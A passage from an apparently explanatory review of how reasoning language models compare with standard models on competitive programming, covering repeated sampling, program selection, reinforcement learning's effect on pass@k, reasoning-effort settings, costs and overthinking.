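The comparison also doesn't show which mistakes reasoning removed, because it includes no standard model. GPT-4o's programs may contain just as few coding errors, in which case the reasoning trace would not explain the clean code. Annotating GPT-4o's failures in the same way would test this.

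The failures on the sample tests are the most informative. The prompt included the correct outputs, and o3-mini wrote about 18,000 tokens per problem, which was enough room to trace its program on the samples. Either it often skipped this step or it made mistakes while tracing. The humans could run the samples before submitting. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues expect models that can run code to make far fewer of these errors, which fits the 285 points that o1-ioi gained by running its programs on sample tests.

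### Does training change more than the length?

Reinforcement learning makes traces longer, but it could also improve what a model does at each step, for instance by making it more likely to think of a good method at once. (Whether training adds new solutions or only makes existing ones likelier is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off gives a partial answer. DeepSeek-V4 has to write out its reasoning to get its 33-point gain on *LiveCodeBench*. However, turning reasoning off removes the extra steps, the search and the checks all at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It also can't rule out that training taught the model skills it uses only while reasoning.

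In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) looked for such a difference inside the models. They compared six reasoning models with standard counterparts on 500 contest problems, 500 mathematics problems and 500 logic puzzles, with five attempts at each. They estimated each problem's difficulty and each model's ability by fitting a Rasch model to the results of 32 language models. The table gives the gaps in ability on the contest problems.

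| Reasoning model | Standard model | Source of the reasoning | Gap in log-odds | Odds of a solve multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Imitating R1 | 3.9 | 49 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Imitating R1 | 3.2 | 24 |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 2.7 | 15 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitating R1 | 2.5 | 13 |
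| Phi-4-Reasoning | Phi-4 | Imitating o3-mini | 2.4 | 11 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Imitating R1 | 2.3 | 10 |

At each token, a layer of the model produces a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer works on. This list changes as the model writes, like a point moving through a space with thousands of dimensions. Gjølbye and colleagues recorded the point every ten tokens, at five layers, until the answer began. They then calculated the path's directness, which is the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the path's length. Directness is 1 for a straight path and near 0 for a very winding one.

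Long paths have low directness simply because they are long. A point that moves at random for N steps ends up about √N steps from where it began, so its directness is about 1/√N, or 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000. Harder problems lead to longer traces, so their paths look less direct even if nothing else changes. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of length for each model and subtracted it.

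Before this correction, the correlation between difficulty and directness on contest problems was −0.73 for the typical reasoning model. After it, the correlation was +0.41 for the typical reasoning model, positive for all six reasoning models, and −0.04 for the standard models. So at a given length, the reasoning models took more direct paths on harder problems, but the standard models did not. This difference appeared in the first tenth of the trace and remained among correct answers alone.

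The two groups differed much less on mathematics (+0.05 and −0.11) and hardly at all on logic puzzles (+0.26 and +0.24). Contest problems also had by far the largest gaps in ability. This is consistent with a link between straighter paths and success, but three types of problem are too few to test it.

The size of the effect depends on the correction method. Gjølbye and colleagues tried four methods, and two gave nearly the same results. The other two still separated reasoning models from standard ones but ranked the individual models quite differently. A second measure, of how unevenly the path bends, was more consistent between methods, but length still had some effect on it.

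Reinforcement learning is also unlikely to explain the difference, because a model can acquire by imitation whatever the measure detects. Five of the six models learned to reason by imitating another model's traces, and only QwQ-32B went through reinforcement learning of its own. QwQ and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B share a standard counterpart, and their corrected correlations are almost identical, at 0.41 and 0.40.

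Gjølbye and colleagues also looked for a cause by changing the hidden states of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A simple statistical probe could partly predict a problem's difficulty from these states. Erasing all the information such a probe could use left the correlation at 0.48. Pushing the states in the probe's direction while the model reasoned had no more effect than pushing them in a random direction. The straighter paths are therefore still only an association, and these tests did not support the most obvious candidate for a cause.

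The text of the traces suggests that straighter paths are linked to search and checking. Three small language models labelled each sentence by its function, such as changing strategy, expressing doubt or verifying a result. On hard problems, straighter paths were associated with changes of strategy and expressions of doubt in the four models trained to imitate R1, and with verification in Phi-4-Reasoning. The labels and the paths come from the same traces, so they don't show whether changing strategy straightens the path, or whether either of them helps to solve the problem.

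## Can a standard model catch up by making many attempts?

A standard model given several attempts comes much closer to matching a reasoning model's single attempt, but it usually still solves fewer hard contest problems. A reasoning model may write five or ten times as many tokens per problem, so a fair test should arguably give the standard model five or ten attempts.

Extra attempts help only if at least one is correct (coverage) and someone can tell which one it is (selection). The pass@k metric measures only coverage, because it uses the hidden tests to identify any correct program. Someone without those tests has to choose a program another way.

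### Five short attempts against one long one

DeepSeek-V3.2 allows a comparison at roughly equal token use. In Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* results, it wrote 4.8 times as many tokens per problem with thinking on as with it off. If the ratio is similar for the interactive problems in *InteractBench*, five attempts with thinking off use about as many tokens as one with it on. Li and colleagues report that with thinking off, the model solved 14.8% of the problems in one attempt and 26.2% in five. With thinking on, it solved 33.2% in one attempt, so the four extra attempts closed about 60% of the gap.

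| Tier | Off, one attempt | Off, five attempts, if all problems had equal chances | Off, five attempts, measured | On, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30.8% | 84.1% | 50.0% | 64.5% |
| Medium | 12.3% | 48.1% | 23.2% | 27.6% |
| Hard | 2.4% | 11.4% | 6.0% | 10.4% |

Suppose the model had the same 2.4% chance of solving every hard problem on each attempt. Five attempts would then all fail with probability 0.976⁵, or 88.6%, so at least one would succeed 11.4% of the time. This would be slightly better than a single attempt with thinking on.

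The measured figure is only 6.0% because the eight successes appear to cluster on four of the 67 hard problems. If they had fallen on problems at random, the chance of their landing on so few would be less than one in ten thousand. A second success on the same problem doesn't raise the figure, and most of the other problems seem to be nearly out of the model's reach. Repeated attempts help most when every problem is equally likely to be solved, and in that case the standard mode would have beaten the reasoning mode on all three tiers.

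Five attempts also raise the reasoning mode's score on the hard tier, from 10.4% to 23.9%. Its lead over the standard model grows from 8 points with one attempt each to 18 points with five each.

The results in *AetherCode* are worse for the standard model. DeepSeek's March 2025 version of V3 solved 8.5% of the problems in one attempt, 10.5% in two and 12.3% in four, while R1 solved 22.3% in one. Four attempts by V3 may use slightly fewer tokens than one by R1, since the first version of R1 wrote about six times as many tokens as this V3 in *LiveCodeBench Pro*. But V3 gained only about two points each time the number of attempts doubled, and at that rate it would need more than 100 attempts to match one by R1.

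*AetherCode* concludes that standard models fall short of reasoning models even with four attempts. This is true of most pairs in its results, but small reasoning models are an exception. GPT-4.1 reached 15.3% in four attempts, while Qwen3-8B reached 10.0% and Qwen3-32B reached 16.3% in one attempt each.

### Fresh attempts, revisions and agents

A standard model could also use its budget to revise one program repeatedly, but this has mostly worked less well than starting over each time. Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking off and showed it what had gone wrong after each failure. It solved 22.7% of the problems within five rounds, compared with 26.2% in five independent attempts. The feedback mainly helped with superficial errors. Compilation errors fell from 5.4% of the remaining failures to 0.8%, while the share of wrong answers hardly changed.

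*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports a similar result for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When given the same number of tokens, none of the other methods tested beat repeated sampling, including two in which a model criticises and revises its own work.

*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) compared independent attempts with a coding agent, which lets a model write, run and debug code over many calls. The comparison used 216 Codeforces problems and budgets of up to two dollars per problem. Independent attempts solved more problems at every budget, including when the model was o3. However, a problem counted as solved if the judge accepted any attempt. This favours a method that submits many programs, because it doesn't have to identify the correct one itself.

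Dong and Shigida also derive a rule for comparing methods of different cost. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a budget C pays for C/c attempts, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^(C/c). With a large enough budget, the best method is therefore the one with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c.

Suppose a reasoning model has a 40% chance of solving a problem and costs five times as much per attempt as a standard model. If the standard model has a 10% chance, the reasoning model's value is 0.102 and the standard model's is 0.105, which is about equal. If the standard model has only a 1% chance, its value falls to 0.010, and the reasoning model is about ten times as good a use of money.

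The rule applies to one problem at a time, and using it on averages can give the wrong answer. Based on the tier averages in *InteractBench*, one attempt by DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking on is worth between 2.5 and 4.5 attempts with it off, but uses as many tokens as 4.8 of them. The standard mode should therefore have won on every tier, but it lost on all three. The averages hide the many problems that the standard mode has almost no chance of solving in one attempt, and no realistic number of attempts is enough for those.

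### Equal time and energy

Token counts can overstate the time needed to make several attempts at once. To produce each token, a processor has to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. If eight attempts run in parallel, the processor reads the weights once for all eight. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) calculate in *Fewer Bits, More Tries* that on an NVIDIA H100 the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only at about 295 texts generated in parallel. A company that serves many users at once already shares these reads among them, so running attempts in parallel saves the most time for someone running a model alone.

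Galanti and colleagues measured the time and energy used by the Instruct (standard) and Thinking (reasoning) versions of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The accuracy figures cover 175 *LiveCodeBench* problems. For each problem, the system ran all the candidate programs on the visible sample tests. Of those that passed, it submitted the one the model had given the highest average probability per token.

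| Version | Attempts | Problems solved by the chosen program | Time for a batch of 40 problems | Energy per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 1 | 43.8% | 115 s | 1,707 J |
| Instruct | 8 | 53.0% | 199 s | 4,317 J |
| Instruct | 50 | 52.6% | 468 s | 11,156 J |
| Thinking | 1 | 51.7% | 186 s | 3,899 J |
| Thinking | 8 | 62.2% | 578 s | 13,670 J |
| Thinking | 50 | 64.6% | 3,020 s | 74,190 J |

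Eight standard attempts took about 7% more time and 11% more energy than one reasoning attempt, and solved 1.3 percentage points more of the problems. The difference is about two problems, so the two approaches tied. This is the best result for a standard model in a matched pair with similar time and energy, and the choice of program didn't depend on the hidden tests.

The limit of 16,384 tokens per attempt probably helped the standard model, because it is tight for a reasoning model on difficult problems. The standard model also seems to reason a good deal, which probably helped it too. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, when asked for code only, reasons inside code comments on hard *LiveCodeBench* problems. On 9% of the problems, it ran until it reached its token limit. The tie may therefore be weak evidence about standard models that answer briefly.

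With 50 attempts per problem, the reasoning model solved 64.6% of the problems and the standard model solved 52.6%, although the reasoning model used 6.7 times as much energy. Most of this 12-point gap arose when the system selected one program from the 50. The standard model wrote at least one correct program for about 65% of the problems, compared with 68% for the reasoning model. But its wrong programs evidently passed the sample tests more often, which made them harder to filter out.

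### Picking one program out of thousands

Before reasoning models, the best contest systems relied on sampling. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, DeepMind's AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million programs per problem and chose ten to submit. AlphaCode 2 reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces, between o1-preview (62nd) and o1 (89th). The percentiles come from different contests and procedures, but they suggest that a model without a reasoning stage could compete with early reasoning models if it made an enormous number of attempts.

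OpenAI used a similar method for o1-ioi, its entry at the 2024 IOI, and published enough detail to show how much selection contributed. The system treated each subtask as a separate problem and sampled 10,000 programs for it. (The paper's account of the live contest gives 10,000 per problem.) It then narrowed them down to at most 50 submissions per problem:

1. The model wrote programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the rules of the subtask. The system kept 256 inputs that at least 75% of the checkers accepted.
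2. It ran every candidate on these inputs and put candidates with identical outputs into the same cluster. Correct programs usually agree with one another, while wrong ones tend to be wrong in different ways.
3. It scored each program with a learned scoring function and subtracted points for failing the public tests or making errors on the generated ones. A cluster's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for each earlier submission from that cluster.
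4. It submitted the best program from the best cluster, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest. After solving a subtask, it discarded programs for larger subtasks that gave different answers on the solved one's inputs.

OpenAI tuned the penalties by simulating earlier olympiads. With this procedure, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600. Fifty submissions chosen at random would have scored 156 on average, so selection added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem and no selection, it scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold.

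A perfect selector would need only one submission per subtask to reach 362 points, enough for a gold medal, from the same set of programs. The actual procedure couldn't identify the programs needed for that score, and it captured a little over a quarter of the points that selection could have added.

o1-ioi was itself a reasoning model, so these scores don't show how far sampling can take a standard model. They do show that long reasoning doesn't remove the need for selection. For o3, OpenAI used a much simpler rule on the same olympiad's problems. It sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most inference compute.

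Galanti and colleagues measured where selection fails for a small standard model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They drew up to 500 programs for each *LiveCodeBench* problem and had the model write tests. CodeT, a method that chooses a program by looking at which candidates pass the same tests, selected a correct one for 26.3% of the problems. An ideal rule using the same test results would have reached 34.0%. For another 9% of the problems, the samples included a correct program, but the tests didn't distinguish it from wrong ones. The S* method addresses these cases by generating inputs on which candidates give different outputs.

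For the remaining 57% of the problems, none of the 500 programs was correct, so no selector could have helped. In the main experiment, 50 attempts had covered 37% of the problems, so ten times as many attempts added only about six percentage points. This model is older and much smaller than the DeepSeek models, but its results follow the same pattern as those on the hard tier of *InteractBench*. The model solves most of the problems it can solve in the first few attempts, and later attempts mostly solve the same problems again.

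### Does training add solutions or make them likelier?

If a standard model occasionally writes a correct program, the training that turns it into a reasoning model may only make it do so more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current reinforcement learning does only this. They compared models before and after training on problems with checkable answers, sampling hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew.

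Their main programming example is CodeR1-Zero, which its developers made by training a standard Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 12,000 programming problems. On 880 *LiveCodeBench* problems, the results were:

| Attempts | Original model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8% | 28.1% |
| 128 | About 50% | 42.8% |

Yue and colleagues also list which problems each model solved in one stretch of about 50. The original model solved 23. The trained model solved 20, and the original also solved 19 of those. If the other problems are similar, the seven-point difference at 128 attempts is far too large to be due to chance.

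The same pattern appeared in mathematics, and it got worse with longer training. On one set of held-out problems, the original model solved 69.1% within 256 attempts. This fell to 68.3% after 150 training steps and 63.9% after 450, even though the success rate on a single attempt kept rising.

By contrast, a Qwen model trained to imitate R1's reasoning traces stayed well ahead of the original model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger teacher, while reinforcement learning only reuses what the model already has. Their argument about reinforcement learning therefore doesn't cover the many small reasoning models that learned by imitating R1.

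One reply was that the training runs had been too short and too narrow. Liu and colleagues trained a model called ProRL for longer and reported new patterns of reasoning, though they acknowledged some loss at large k. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected to the measure itself. In mathematics, a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and hundreds of attempts make such a lucky answer more likely. They had another language model check the working, and counted an attempt only if both the working and the answer were correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of the original model for up to 1,024 attempts.

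The objection is much weaker for programming because, as Yue and colleagues point out, a program that passes every hidden test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. Luck therefore can't explain the CodeR1-Zero result. Wen and colleagues cite a more relevant result from Chen and colleagues, whose trained model kept its lead on version 6 of *LiveCodeBench* as the number of attempts grew. So the original models don't always overtake the trained ones, even on code.

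Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether such crossovers are statistically sound, mostly on mathematics problems. Two curves can cross by chance, so Yang required clear evidence both that the trained model led at some number of attempts and that it trailed at a larger one. Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, one met this standard, narrowly, and none did after a correction for testing so many models.

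Token limits were part of the problem, because the original models wrote longer answers and reached the limit more often. For one pair of models on the same 1,000 problems, there was no crossover with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000. Yang then ran a cleaner test with 1,060 new problems and the highest limit. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one of them ProRL, fell behind their originals at some point between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss.

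The losses came from a small group of problems. The original model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. On average, training helped even with hard problems, but on 2–3% of the problems that the original model could solve, the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer.

These losses have little effect on a single attempt but greatly reduce the chance of success over hundreds. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training lowers the chance per attempt to 0.01%, the chance over 256 attempts falls to 2.5%.

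*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes an explanation for this. Training samples only a limited number of attempts at each problem, so it can reinforce a common but wrong approach before a rare correct one appears. The paper's model of training predicts that the losses fall on problems the original model solves occasionally, because it has no correct solutions to lose on problems it never solves.

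Training can also enable a model to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked mathematics problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. The trained model learned to solve a fair number of them, but as training continued, it lost the ability to solve more and more of the problems it could solve before. The total number of problems a model can solve may therefore fall even though it has learned to solve new ones.

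The distinction between a new solution and a likelier one is also unclear. Errors add up over a long solution, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making each step more reliable can therefore bring new problems within reach. If a solution needs 15 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in 33,000 attempts. If training raises the chance for each step to 90%, the model succeeds 21% of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but it now regularly solves a problem that it would almost certainly have failed to solve in 1,000 attempts before training.

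All the models that Yue, Wen and Yang tested have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and most had far less reinforcement learning than a leading reasoning model. Among larger models, standard models show no sign of catching up within a few attempts. R1's lead over V3 in *AetherCode* grows from 14 points at one attempt each to 20 points at four. DeepSeek-V3.2's gain from thinking in *InteractBench* grows from 18 points at one attempt to 25 at five. Standard models might still overtake reasoning models at several hundred attempts, but they would use many times the tokens of a single reasoning attempt, and someone would still have to find the correct program among all the attempts.

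## How much does further thinking buy, and at what cost?

More reasoning usually helps even a model that already reasons at length, but the gains shrink as the token count grows. The gains are close to zero on short, easy programming tasks, while on hard contest problems, going from high to maximum effort can still add almost 300 rating points. Some papers conclude that long reasoning is harmful, but much of their evidence is that failed attempts are longer than successful ones, which would be true even if length were harmless.

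### From High to Max

Turning thinking on raises DeepSeek-V4-Pro's *LiveCodeBench* score by 33 points. *DeepSeek-V4* also gives results for a further step, from Think High to Think Max:

| Test | V4-Pro, High | V4-Pro, Max | V4-Flash, High | V4-Flash, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LiveCodeBench* | 89.8% | 93.5% | 88.4% | 91.6% |
| Codeforces rating | 2919 | 3206 | 2816 | 3052 |

V4-Pro's gain of 3.7 points on *LiveCodeBench* looks minor. Its gain of 287 rating points looks large, and under the rating formula it multiplies the odds of solving any given problem by 5.2. Much of the contrast comes from the scales. At High, V4-Pro fails only 10.2% of the *LiveCodeBench* problems, so it had at most 10.2 points left to gain. A rating has no such ceiling. The formula gives these chances of a solve:

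| Problem's rating | High (2919) | Max (3206) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 0.4 |
| 2500 | 91.8% | 98.3% | 6.5 |
| 3000 | 38.5% | 76.6% | 38.1 |
| 3500 | 3.4% | 15.5% | 12.1 |

A benchmark made up mostly of problems like those in the first two rows will show a small gain, regardless of how much the extra reasoning helps on harder problems.

The ceiling explains only part of the difference. V4-Pro's odds of success on *LiveCodeBench* rise by a factor of only 1.6, or about 85 rating points. Averaging over problems of mixed difficulty shrinks a lead even when the lead is measured in log-odds, and this probably accounts for some of the remaining difference.

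DeepSeek trained Max with a lighter length penalty than High and tested it with a context of 384,000 tokens instead of 128,000. According to DeepSeek's description, Max also uses a special system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's request. The 287 points are the combined effect of all three differences.

### Ten submissions per problem

DeepSeek's rating method allows the model up to ten attempts at each problem rather than one. For each of the 114 problems, the model wrote 32 programs, from which DeepSeek drew ten at random, put them in random order and treated them as one contestant's submissions. It scored them by the rule OpenAI had used for o3, which gives less credit after failed attempts, and converted the resulting rank into a rating. DeepSeek averaged the rating over all possible draws and orderings, and then over the 14 contests.

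Suppose 3 of the 32 programs for a problem are correct. One program drawn at random is correct 9% of the time, but a draw of ten includes at least one correct program with probability 1 − C(29, 10)/C(32, 10), or 69%. The rating is therefore closer to pass@10 than to pass@1, apart from the penalty for failed submissions. Unlike OpenAI with o3, DeepSeek did not try to pick out the better programs. Its experts also built the tests, and if those tests are weaker than the official ones, all the ratings are somewhat too high.

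Ratings from different reports are hard to compare even when the method stays the same. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists V4-Pro at Max with a rating of 3348, up from 3206 in an earlier report, and V4-Flash with 3289, up from 3052. Both models' scores on a science test rose too, so DeepSeek probably tested newer versions of them. Of the 552 points between V4-Pro at High and V4.1-Flash at Max, higher effort accounts for 287, the change between reports for 142, and the difference between the two models at Max for the remaining 123.

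### Effort as a number

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash accepts any effort level from 1 to 100, written into the prompt. During training, each reasoning token reduced the reward by an amount proportional to

k(b) = k₀ · exp(−(b − b_min)/τ),

where b is the effort level, b_min the lowest level used in training, k₀ the penalty at that level, and τ a constant that sets how quickly the penalty fades. There was also a cap on the total deduction. Ideally, the model should keep reasoning until the next token adds less to its chance of success than it costs in penalty. DeepSeek assumes that the benefit of each further token falls exponentially as the trace grows. If so, equal steps in effort add roughly equal numbers of tokens, and each batch of tokens buys less than the one before. DeepSeek offers this as a simplified motivation for the formula and doesn't claim that real traces follow it exactly.

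The measured returns diminish as effort rises. Raising effort from 25 to 100 lifts the average score on eight benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% but takes about 2.5 times as many tokens. Settings between 60 and 80 reach most of the maximum accuracy with less than half the tokens used at 100. Since effort 25 already uses about 40% of the maximum, well over half of the extra tokens come above that range, where they add little accuracy.

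The benchmarks behind this average differ widely in how much they gain. *LiveCodeBench* rises only 2.6 points over the whole range of effort. MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition mathematics problems, rises from 25.3% to 65.6%, while the average response grows from 29,100 tokens to 86,100. No benchmark gets worse with more effort. The eight benchmarks don't include Codeforces, so they don't directly measure the returns on hard contest problems, but the Apex result suggests that *LiveCodeBench* is now too easy to show them.

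### Tokens and olympiad results

Zou and colleagues tested OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high effort. With the best of eight programs counting, the models fully solved these shares of the olympiad problems in *LiveOIBench* at the two higher levels:

| Tier | 120B, medium effort | 120B, high effort | 20B, medium effort | 20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
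| Easy | 87.3% | 92.3% | 81.7% | 86.6% |
| Medium | 33.3% | 54.9% | 29.9% | 42.4% |
| Hard | 19.7% | 30.8% | 12.8% | 17.9% |

With extra reasoning, the larger model went from outscoring 60% of human contestants to 73%, and the smaller model from 54% to 58%. The larger model gained 5 percentage points on easy problems, 22 on medium ones and 11 on hard ones. In log-odds, these gains are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, so the extra reasoning was at least as effective on hard problems as on easy ones.

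Higher effort can make up for a smaller model. GPT-OSS-20B at high effort fully solved 52.8% of the problems, compared with 47.8% for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, though the larger model outscored slightly more contestants because partial marks count. At low effort, going from 20 to 120 billion parameters raised the pass rate by an average of 18% across 15 topics, while raising the smaller model's effort from low to high increased it by 113%. These gains are relative, so they look largest where the starting pass rate was low. On segment trees, for example, the smaller model's pass rate rose from 13% to 48%, compared with 56% to 69% on simple implementation tasks.

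Token counts are a poor guide to results when comparing different models. GPT-5 outscored 82% of contestants while using fewer than 20,000 tokens per problem, and Zou and colleagues found that OpenAI's models generally got better results than other companies' models for the same number of tokens. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote nearly twice as many tokens as o3-mini but was rated 443 points lower.

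How a model uses the extra tokens may explain some of this. At higher effort, GPT-OSS-120B devoted more of its trace to analysing the problem, drafting code and checking, but not to switching between approaches. Stronger models also switched approaches less. GPT-OSS-120B itself labelled these activities, and 86% of the 313 labels checked manually were correct.

### Cost per problem

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues published the average tokens and cost per problem for every model in *LiveCodeBench Pro*. These figures are from mid-2025:

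| Model | Tokens | Cost | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 23,819 | $0.105 | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29,879 | $0.299 | 1992 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16,716 | $0.037 | 1442 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, maximum reasoning | 19,075 | $0.286 | 992 |
| DeepSeek V3, March 2025 version | 2,712 | $0.003 | 984 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2,131 | $0.017 | 889 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning | 3,554 | $0.053 | 804 |

o4-mini-high wrote 11 times as many tokens as GPT-4.1 but cost only six times as much, because each token was cheaper. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) warns that price lists can put models in the wrong order of actual cost for this reason. A model with cheap tokens may need a great many of them.

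Dividing the average cost by the pass rate gives about 13 cents per solved easy problem for o4-mini-high and 7 cents for GPT-4.1. The o4-mini-high figure is probably too high, since the average includes harder problems with longer traces. On medium problems, o4-mini-high cost about 20 cents per solve, and GPT-4.1 solved none.

*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) analysed 151 test runs on seven benchmarks, using prices from late May 2026. In the median run with reasoning on, reasoning tokens made up 94.7% of the cost. A million output tokens from Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, cost $3.60 from a cloud provider. At that price, a 20,000-token answer would cost about 7 cents, and a 120,000-token answer, the average length for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in NVIDIA's olympiad tests, would cost about 43 cents.

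Running the same Qwen model on one's own server costs only 14 cents per million tokens, according to Wani and colleagues at Lenovo, which sells such servers. This estimate assumes that the server, which costs about a million dollars over five years, is busy all the time.

### Overthinking on easy tasks

Researchers call reasoning "overthinking" when it adds tokens without improving the answer, or makes the answer worse. The clearest programming evidence for the milder form comes from *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen3-32B five times with reasoning on and off on two sets of short Python tasks. Each task asks for a function and a harder one that uses it. On HumanEval Pro, reasoning raised the pass rate from 71.1% to 76.5%. On MBPP Pro, the model wrote a median of over 2,200 reasoning tokens per task, but the pass rate rose only from 68.1% to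 69.5%, which could be due to chance. For one task, finding the two closest numbers in a list, the model wrote 7,430 reasoning tokens and then twelve lines of code.

Huang and colleagues also cut short stored traces from four reasoning models and had Qwen3-32B, with reasoning off, write a program from what remained. Keeping only the first half caused no statistically significant loss in accuracy for any of the four models on these two sets or on a third, made up of real software bugs. But accuracy was lower in ten of the twelve comparisons, so the second half probably helps a little. With Qwen3-32B's own traces on HumanEval Pro, the pass rate was 76.8% with the full trace, 74.2% with half and 72.0% with a quarter, the last barely above its score without reasoning.

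Evidence that extra reasoning lowers scores is weaker. Wani and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 lost 0.5 points on *LiveCodeBench* between medium and "xhigh" effort, while their figures imply that it used a little over three times as many tokens. They suggest overthinking as the cause, but half a point is only five problems even on a set of a thousand. They also found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 1.7 points between High and Max on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. In DeepSeek's own test, the same step raised the score by 1.0 point, so the change is probably noise.

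### Answers that never arrive

More reasoning effort can lower a score when it leaves too few tokens for the answer. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) found that, in a guessing game based on Wikipedia articles, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort sometimes used up to 61,000 tokens reasoning about one move and reached its 64,000-token limit before finishing its visible answer. Raising the limit didn't help because the reasoning expanded to fill it. The model had to run at medium effort, where it beat two other models running at high effort.

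Token limits can also change which model looks best. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models on mathematics problems. Qwen-3.6-Plus averaged 92.2% without a limit, the highest of the six, but scored 0.1% with a 1,000-token limit. Step-Flash averaged 87.3% without a limit, the lowest, but solved 48.6% of the easiest set with 1,000 tokens because it wrote shorter traces on those problems. Limits cut off the long traces on harder problems first, as probably happened to R1 in *AetherCode*.

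GPT-OSS-20B sometimes fails in the opposite way. Zou and colleagues report that it often outputs no program when it predicts that it will have too little time to reason, and the judge records the missing program as a compilation error.

### Why failed attempts are longer

Failed attempts are usually longer than successful ones. *Know When to Stop* (2026) examined 960 traces from a small model on 30 competition mathematics problems and found that accuracy fell steadily as traces got longer. The paper takes this as confirmation that the extra computation is largely unproductive. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), performance typically rises and then falls as traces get longer.

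Difficulty alone can produce the first pattern. Suppose a model uses 5,000 tokens on each easy problem and solves 90% of them, and uses 30,000 on each hard problem and solves 10%. With equal numbers of each, successful attempts average 7,500 tokens and failed ones 27,500. Length has no effect on success in this example, but hard problems lead to both longer traces and more failures.

Comparing attempts at the same problem doesn't remove the difficulty, because a model tends to stop once it reaches an answer with high confidence. If every 1,000 tokens of reasoning had a 10% chance of producing the right idea, and the model stopped when it found that idea or after 30,000 tokens, successful attempts would average about 8,700 tokens. Failed attempts would all last 30,000 tokens, more than three times as long. More reasoning would still help, since stopping all attempts at 10,000 tokens would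 cut the success rate from 96% to 65%.

Reading the traces doesn't settle whether longer thinking does harm either. *LongReasonArena* (2025) found that failed traces often move from one wrong answer to another, return to results they had already rejected and repeat the same checks. Those tokens were evidently wasted, but a model that stopped earlier would have submitted one of the wrong answers. Longer thinking does harm only if the model would have given a right answer had it stopped sooner, as with some models in *AlgBench* that abandoned a correct method.

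A better test changes the amount of reasoning and keeps the model and problems the same. The effort settings of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-OSS allow this, and both models did better on programming problems at higher effort. The main evidence against more effort comes from tests of agents. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found lower accuracy at higher effort in most of its runs. The longer-traces argument can't explain that result, but the agents were doing a different kind of work from writing one program for a contest judge.
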